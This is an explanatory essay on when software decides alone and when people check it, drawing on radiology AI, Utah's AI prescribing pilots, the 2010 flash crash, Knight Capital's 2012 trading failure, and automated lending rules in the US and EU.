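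Medicare's extra payments helped spread software that did little good. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The way an insurer pays can therefore speed the adoption of supervised software as well as delay that of unsupervised software, regardless of how well either works.

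### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

European regulators have allowed software to report some X-rays alone. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, examines chest X-rays of adults. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it reports and signs off those in which it finds nothing abnormal and sends the rest to a radiologist. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in 2026. It recommends the unsupervised version to hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one, a form of staged release.

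The software can be very cautious because it can refer any doubtful film to a person. Radiology Today reports a Danish test in which an AI tool flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones. Most of the films were abnormal, so the tool would have cut the radiologists' reading by only 7.8%. By a rough calculation, it also cleared about ten abnormal films, or one in 13 of all the films it cleared, although the researcher Plesner said that none of its mistakes was major.

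The same tool would do much better among mostly healthy people. If 95% of films were normal, it would clear about 27% of all films, and only about one in 600 cleared films would be abnormal. This helps explain why a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for routine check-ups of employees and drivers, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year for all purposes.

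Britain does not allow AI to report X-rays unsupervised. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report. This is a drawback because the country is about 30% short of the radiologists it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Even if the rule changed, British law has not settled whether the hospital or the software maker should pay for an unsupervised error. Support for autonomous AI may also be low. In one survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

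Nash and colleagues also note that hospitals now catch mistakes partly by comparing different radiologists' reports, a check that films read only by software would not get. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the software classifies as normal. As with sampled factory parts, this would mainly help reveal changes, such as a drop in the software's accuracy after a hospital replaces its X-ray equipment.

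### How software changes the person who checks it

Radiologists who work with software can trust it too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Knowable Magazine distinguishes this from automation complacency, in which long experience with a reliable system makes people less watchful for its rare errors. Doctors can also trust software too little. They override about half of the warnings from electronic medical records, such as those about drug interactions.

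Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and another group read the same films without them. Those with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that many readers assumed a film without a prompt was clean. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong computer advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues without it. The software in the trial and the review was primitive by current standards, but Knowable Magazine reports that wrong AI predictions also sharply reduced the accuracy of experienced radiologists in another study.

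These findings matter for the catch rate in the break-even rule. The 2004 trial suggests that a radiologist who finds 68% of cancers alone will catch less than 68% of those the software misses, because the software's mistake influences the person who is supposed to correct it. The radiologist and the software may also miss the same cancers because faint tumours are hard for anyone to see.

Nina Kottler, who oversees AI at the radiology company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives Knowable Magazine the example of software that is 95% accurate and a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 of its results. The software makes five errors per 100 results and the radiologist rejects one result, so the catch rate, the share of errors the radiologist catches, is at most 20%. Hospitals can calculate this maximum from their own records without knowing which readings were wrong. Kottler recommends that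 they monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the software and talk to those who agree too often or too seldom.

Newer software raises the question of how much the human adds. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large study in which reviewers judged chest X-ray reports written by AI and by radiologists. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and found missed abnormalities at rates of 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. If AI and radiologists are about equally accurate, a second reading helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The reviewers also rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, which suggests that what counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion.

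A second look does not necessarily save time. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* followed a Norwegian health trust that introduced software for reading fractures. Patients moved through the hospital more smoothly, but the radiologists gained no extra time.

### The second reader leaves first

Screening programmes in much of Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% of the images are normal. Software can replace one of them without the legal and insurance problems of an unsigned report, because the other still signs it. The software also needs less evidence to justify its use, since the second reader would add only cancers that both the first reader and the software miss.

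The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

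*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
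| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met this standard. AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers goes too far, because a difference of that size could easily be chance. The higher sensitivity is less likely to be chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post. The lower workload amounts to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two.

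Older computer-aided detection software gave radiologists more marks to check but didn't help them find more cancer. The MASAI trial used better software, both to mark mammograms and to decide which ones a second radiologist should read. The trial can't separate the effects of these two uses. It also doesn't show what would happen without a radiologist, because at least one read every mammogram.

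Britain is now running a larger trial of the same step. In November 2026 the health service began inviting women to the £10 million trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. It will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the national cancer director promises that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

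Software has now been approved to replace the first reader too. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certification for software that clears normal mammograms with no radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads each mammogram the software does not clear. Vara had previously obtained approval for its software to act as an independent second reader, so here too approval came for one reader at a time. Adoption depends on national screening guidelines, some of which forbid the practice, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

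The main study behind the certification did not test this use, because two radiologists still read the mammograms. It covered 463,094 German women, and radiologists who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Vara relies on a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading when these move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden fault, but a gradual decline would be harder to notice because nobody looks at the cleared images and a missed cancer may take up to two years to appear. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a site would need about 60,000 screenings to distinguish a 10% fall in detection from chance. The European Union's human oversight requirement for AI in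 medical devices applies only from August 2028.

### The forecast of 2016

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", and expected computers to replace them within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) confirms that the number of radiologists has grown, and Knowable Magazine cites projections that it will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

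Hinton was more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. Software now matches or exceeds radiologists on many individual tasks, but reading images is only part of their work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. That share is probably higher for the many radiologists who now read scans from home. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans faster, and doctors ordered more of them. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%.

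In April 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed it. In breast screening, software would read every mammogram and radiologists would see only those it flagged. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* quotes a San Diego radiologist, Mohammed Suhail, who replied that reading by AI alone would immediately cause patients harm and death. Futurism also cites a Stanford study in which general-purpose AI models scored well on chest X-ray tests without receiving any images. That is a good reason to distrust test scores, but it is weak evidence about specialised mammography software that has worked on real patients. The European evidence doesn't support Suhail's certainty, but it doesn't go as far as Katz's plan. MASAI kept at least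 one radiologist on every mammogram. American clinics usually have only one, and Katz would remove that reader from the mammograms the software didn't flag.

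## Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

The rules would have to change before Mitchell Katz could stop using radiologists to read New York's mammograms. Utah has an office that can waive such rules for one company at a time. Since January 2026 it has let an AI system renew prescriptions, and since 5 October 2026 another system has written new prescriptions for acne. Doctors check every decision at first and are due to check fewer as results come in.

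US federal law requires a prescription for medicines that are unsafe to take without professional supervision, and the states license the people who may write one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists doctors, physician assistants and some nurse practitioners as prescribers. A licence shows patients that the prescriber has passed tests of competence, and the state can revoke it. Renewals also require a licensed person. In a letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a new judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works.

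### How Utah suspends a rule

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under relaxed rules, for a limited time and under supervision. Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't act alone because the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

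Under an agreement, the law stays the same, but the division promises not to enforce certain provisions, such as the ban on unlicensed practice, against one named company for one described use. The promise lasts up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time. In the state's agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, the division also promises not to discipline doctors merely for letting the software issue renewals in their names. Every prescription therefore still carries a doctor's name, even if no doctor read it before it reached the pharmacy.

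Patients keep their right to sue. Each company must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI, and its terms of service can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The office asks to see the insurance policy before it signs, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. Some malpractice insurers exclude AI altogether, so this condition could keep out a small company that can't find cover. The condition also makes the company that saves the doctor's time responsible for the AI's errors.

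### Renewals of existing prescriptions

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, signed its agreement in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or label, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the charge at $4.

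The list of nearly 200 drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the original agreement, a doctor would approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000 after they were issued, and then check 5% to 10% each month. The first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. The state has since required 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to the next stage. It also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

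Seven months into the pilot, a doctor still approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

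The 97% figure makes the software look better than a stricter test would, because only one of two doctors had to agree with it. Even so, neither doctor agreed with about one in 33 of the renewals it recommended. Some of this disagreement is ordinary difference of opinion. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. In an early update on the pilot, the state's AI office said that the risk in the disputed cases was minor to moderate at most and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

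The software was also sometimes too cautious. It sent 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all requests, were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The first results would then describe an earlier version of the system, so the doctors would need to collect some of the evidence again.

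The published results have two further weaknesses. The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine or a fainting spell, the software and the doctor can both approve a dangerous renewal, which then counts as agreement. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this problem at the May meeting. Reviewing every case may catch almost none of these errors. Access to the patient's medical record would help more, and the state's slides list stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

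Doctronic replies that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board suggests. In its proposal to the state, it says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that a lapsed prescription can harm people too, especially in rural counties with few doctors. The board judges the software against how renewals should work, while Doctronic judges it against how many are actually done. A trial that sent similar patients to the software and to ordinary clinics, then followed their health, would test both claims better than agreement rates can.

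### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's software has a harder task than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the drug, but its errors are likely to do less damage. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a medical questionnaire and photograph their faces. The software scores the acne and selects one of eight creams or gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must refer patients to a doctor if their acne is severe or if they are pregnant or breastfeeding. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month more, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

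The pilot is a staged release, in which good results at each stage allow less supervision at the next.

| Stage | Patients | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Doctors review every prescription weekly, after the software has sent it |
| 3 | All later patients | Doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

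To advance, Nolla must show that doctors agree with the software in at least 95% of cases and that it has missed no "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Hard stops are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require the software to hand the patient to a doctor. If a severe adverse event occurs at any stage, the pilot returns to full review of prescriptions before they go out.

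By the 3/p rule, 100 cases without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show that it is below 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams. Suppose that a review costs $10 and catches 70% of errors, and that a wrong cream costs the patient $200 in sore skin and wasted treatment. Review is then worth its cost only if the error rate is above about 7%, and 42 cases without an error would show with the same confidence that it is lower.

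Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. A patient who wrongly stays on it may bleed badly, and one who wrongly goes without it may have a stroke. If the average error cost $100,000 and the other figures stayed the same, review would be worthwhile until errors were rarer than 1 in 7,000. Showing that errors were that rare would take 21,000 error-free renewals, while 250 of them in a group of medicines would rule out only error rates above 1.2%. These costs are invented for illustration, but they show why a schedule that suits acne creams would be far too short for blood thinners.

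One of Nolla's tests would allow five disagreements in 100 cases, although the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. Many of those disagreements may only concern which of two suitable creams to use. The hard-stop test allows no misses, but few patients will need a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the software catches all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

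Nolla can also test its hard stops on invented patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its medical adviser said the company had tried more than 10,000 cases before the launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the software agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Such tests can't show how often real patients give wrong answers.

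In the last stage, the monthly sample mainly guards against sudden deterioration. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include an error if the error rate had jumped to 5%. If the rate had risen to 1%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the sample contained no errors.

Utah requires a higher rate of agreement for some riskier drugs. Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, must reach more than 98% agreement and later more than 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's threshold is 95%. However, a higher threshold doesn't make up for a small number of cases.

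### The doctors' objections

The medical board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after its launch. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but for the later phases, when the board's concern becomes more serious, the state could offer only reviews after the fact and random samples.

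The board ratified its letter unanimously in May, but the board only advises the state and could not stop the pilot. It gained some influence over later pilots. The office set up a working group with the board, and Nolla met with the board before getting approval. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The office has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

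The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the software misses important problems before anyone lets it renew prescriptions alone. This is the most persuasive objection to the Doctronic pilot, because agreement rates, the pilot's main published measure, can't detect mistakes that the software and the reviewer share. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required of human doctors. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that acne treatments carry much less risk than many other drugs, which is true but doesn't address the concerns about Doctronic.

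Pharmacists remain involved throughout, and can see when an AI issued a prescription and refer it to one of the company's doctors. Once prescriptions no longer need approval in advance, the pharmacist will be the last professional to see the prescription before the patient takes the drug, but won't have examined the patient. The state reports that some pharmacists find the service convenient for renewals. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, warns of unresolved questions for pharmacies that operate across state lines, since Utah's promise binds only Utah's regulators.

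Utah can't waive the FDA's authority over medical devices. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system is a device under the agency's own guidance. The company considers the system part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The eye-screening software had to meet fixed accuracy targets in a trial before the FDA authorised it, whereas Doctronic is gathering much of its evidence on patients already using the service.

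### Other states and the federal government

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Licensing would go further than Utah's temporary promises by giving software a permanent legal status. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states with laws on how clinicians may use AI in care, and some of those laws reserve particular decisions for people.

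A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing psychotherapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks such as scheduling. Since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional in California may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Software may still approve a claim by itself.

California's rule requires human review of insurance denials, which can leave a patient untreated if they are wrong, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money. With prescriptions, a wrong approval can injure the patient, so Utah's doctors begin by checking what the software approves. It is harder to decide what a person should check in therapy, because a harmful remark may hurt the patient before anyone reviews the conversation, and a patient may get worse for other reasons.

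The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had authorised the product. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would allow AI developers waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In November 2026, Holland & Knight still listed the federal prescription requirement among the limits Utah could not change.

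Payment is a separate obstacle. Medicare's fees reflect a clinician's work on each visit, while autonomous software is expensive to build but costs almost nothing for each additional use. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a new payment category for software-based services, including eye screening, and asked for comments on how to pay for care that uses AI. Until insurers decide how to pay for such care, patients who want an AI prescriber may have to pay the $4 or $5 themselves.

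## Share trading and lending decisions

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders to stock exchanges in a second, so nobody could read each one first, the way Utah's doctors can read an AI's prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Lending software decides more slowly and people could check its work, but lenders also let it decide many applications alone.

Both kinds of software estimate a probability and compare an expected gain with an expected loss. A trading program buys when it expects a price rise large enough to cover the cost of trading. Suppose that a lender earns $600 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability d, the loan is worth making when

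(1 − d)·$600 > d·$6,000

which holds when d is below about 9.1%. The law treats the two calculations very differently. A refused borrower may demand reasons or, in Europe, a human decision, while a trading program owes no explanation to the seller whose shares it declines to buy.

### How orders left the trading floor

Until the 1970s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange received orders and agreed on prices. In 1976 the exchange began to deliver small orders electronically, though a person on the floor still completed the trade. Over the following decades, computers took over matching buyers and sellers. As trading spread across competing exchanges, brokers needed software to find the best price and split large orders into small ones.

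By most estimates, high-frequency trading firms account for roughly half of US share trading. Their programs decide on their own what to buy and sell, within fractions of a second. Automated trading makes up well over half of the total if it includes programs that carry out the decisions of pension funds and other investors. These figures are approximate because exchanges publish how many shares change hands but not whether a person chose each order.

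Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* reports that an average of 17.58 billion shares, worth $824 billion, traded each day in 2025. If all of that trading took place in the normal six and a half hours, an average of $35 million of shares changed hands every second. The price may move while an order waits five seconds for approval, so the delay adds to the review cost c in the break-even rule even if the reviewer is unpaid.

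The firm that uses the software also pays for most of the software's mistakes. A broker that buys the wrong shares must sell them at whatever price it can get, and it can calculate the financial loss within minutes. It therefore has a strong reason to prevent errors, unlike the firms in the model by Catalini and colleagues that leave others to bear the risk. But a large enough mistake can also move prices for everyone else.

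### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a large investor decided to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. A person could have managed the sale, but according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators found that the trader chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and completed the order within 20 minutes.

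The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, and bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the American futures regulator, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. But the algorithm's rule was dangerous in a falling market, because panic raises trading volume and higher volume made the algorithm sell faster.

In the flash crash, prices fell too quickly for anyone to intervene usefully. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. Nobody can analyse a market in five seconds, so the pause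 probably worked by giving new buy orders time to arrive.

Individual shares did not recover as soon as futures did. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but brokers' systems sent orders to other venues, where there were fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the futures pause had ended, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price, so an investor who had sold at half price could not rely on a cancellation.

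### Automatic limits in place of approval

Regulators responded with automatic limits. American exchanges now reject trades outside a price band around each share's recent average, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band. The pause applies on every venue, which closes the gap that the Accenture trades exposed. This matters more now that slightly over half of US share trading takes place away from the exchanges, according to Rosenblatt. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, the market stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020.

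Brokers must also apply limits before an order reaches the market. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own, and it doesn't require a person to approve any of them.

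The European Union's counterpart, part of a law called MiFID II, has applied since 2018. Firms must test their algorithms, limit the price, size and number of orders, and have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Staff must also watch the firm's automated trading in real time, so a person supervises the system as a whole but not each order.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

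Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC described its collapse in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. One of Knight's programs took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to various exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August 2012.

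The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted from its servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg to stop, and it never tested Power Peg again.

In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the program's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened.

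When trading began at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

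Knight did have people overseeing its trading. Senior staff saw a large position build up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen gave no warnings, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The program kept trading while staff searched for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

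An automatic limit would have helped Knight because the failure happened so fast. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they passed the $2 million limit in the first second. A $100 million automatic shutoff would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. At the same loss of seven cents per dollar of shares, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A person taking five seconds to approve each of the 4 million trades would have needed nearly three working years.

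People could still have prevented the failure. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missing code. The check might have taken a second technician a few minutes, at a time when there was no pressure to hurry. In automated trading, people can usefully test a program, set its limits and decide when to disconnect it, but they can contribute almost nothing to individual orders.

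Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the market access rule, according to SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, yet even the risk of losing that much had not made Knight careful enough. In October 2011, one of its systems mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in similar ways. In the certificate for 2012, its chief executive stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. By the time of the settlement, Knight had combined with a rival, GETCO.

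An automatic limit can check every order at almost no cost and without the lapses in attention of a human supervisor. It catches nearly every error that crosses the limit but misses those that stay within it. The selling algorithm of 2010 sent many small orders, as its user intended, so a limit on order size would have let them all through, but a minimum price would have stopped it. Limits can also block legitimate trades, but a brief pause usually does little harm, so firms and exchanges can set them cautiously.

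### Which loans still reach a person

The American company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, and loan officers at first used the scores as advice when making decisions. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting. The software assesses the borrower's income, debts, credit history and deposit, and either recommends the loan or refers it to an underwriter. The lender's staff still check documents.

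Small personal loans can go through with no person involved. Upstart, an American company that arranges loans online, reported in late 2024 that about nine in ten of its loans were fully automated. The figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it omits applicants whom the software refused or who gave up. It is also one of the highest published figures and can't be applied to banks in general.

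The break-even rule explains much of this pattern. Suppose that software wrongly approves 2% of applications, that an underwriter catches half of these errors, and that a review costs $50. On a credit card where a default loses $1,000, a review saves $10 on average, which is less than it costs. On the $10,000 loan that loses $6,000, it saves $60, slightly more than it costs. On a business loan that could lose $300,000, it saves $3,000. Business loans also differ more from one another, and lenders have fewer past cases to train their software on.

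Human underwriters may not be a better safeguard than software for ordinary loans. The finance researchers Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied an experiment in which a car lender randomly assigned applications to software or human underwriters. The software's loans had about 7% fewer defaults and earned about 10% more profit, and its advantage was larger on complicated loans. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the software received easier cases, but we can learn little about mortgages or large business loans from one car lender.

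Automated lending doesn't remove discrimination. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared interest rates on American mortgages with a government-backed guarantee against default, so the borrower's risk could not justify a higher rate. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than others with equivalent loans. Online lenders had a similar gap to other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a smaller gap on some other government-insured loans. Software may stop a loan officer from treating applicants differently in person, but a company can still program it to charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

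### The refusal that nobody sees

A lender discovers a wrong approval when the borrower stops paying, but it never discovers a wrong refusal, because the refused applicant has no loan from it to repay. To test refusals directly, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people its software rejects. If those applicants had a 15% chance of default, the lender in the earlier example would expect to lose $390 on each loan, or $390,000 on a sample of 1,000.

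The lender also has little financial reason to review refusals. A wrong refusal costs it the $600 it would have earned on the loan. If 2% of refusals are wrong and a $50 review catches half of those errors, each review saves the lender an average of only $6. The applicant, however, may lose a home or have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. Without outside pressure, a lender will therefore spend its underwriters' time on approvals and let software refuse applicants without human review. California addresses the same imbalance in health insurance by letting software approve treatment but not deny it.

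Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, and the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Someone who learns that the lender counted a debt they had already repaid can correct the record and apply again. But federal law gives applicants no right to have a person reconsider the application, so a lender may automate every step, including the refusal letter.

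### A right to human intervention in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

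A European lender that qualifies for an exception can let software decide first and have a person review only the decisions that applicants contest. This costs far less than reviewing every refusal, and applicants can point out errors that the lender can't see. It depends on applicants knowing that software made the decision and having enough information to challenge it.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), took up that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated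 her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

Neither company would explain the score to the loan applicant. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the EU court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided one.

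Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much weight the machine's output carries, even if a human formally makes the decision. A bank employee who turns down nearly everyone with a low score catches almost no wrong scores, much like the radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results. Article 22 still covers the score when such an employee makes the final decision.

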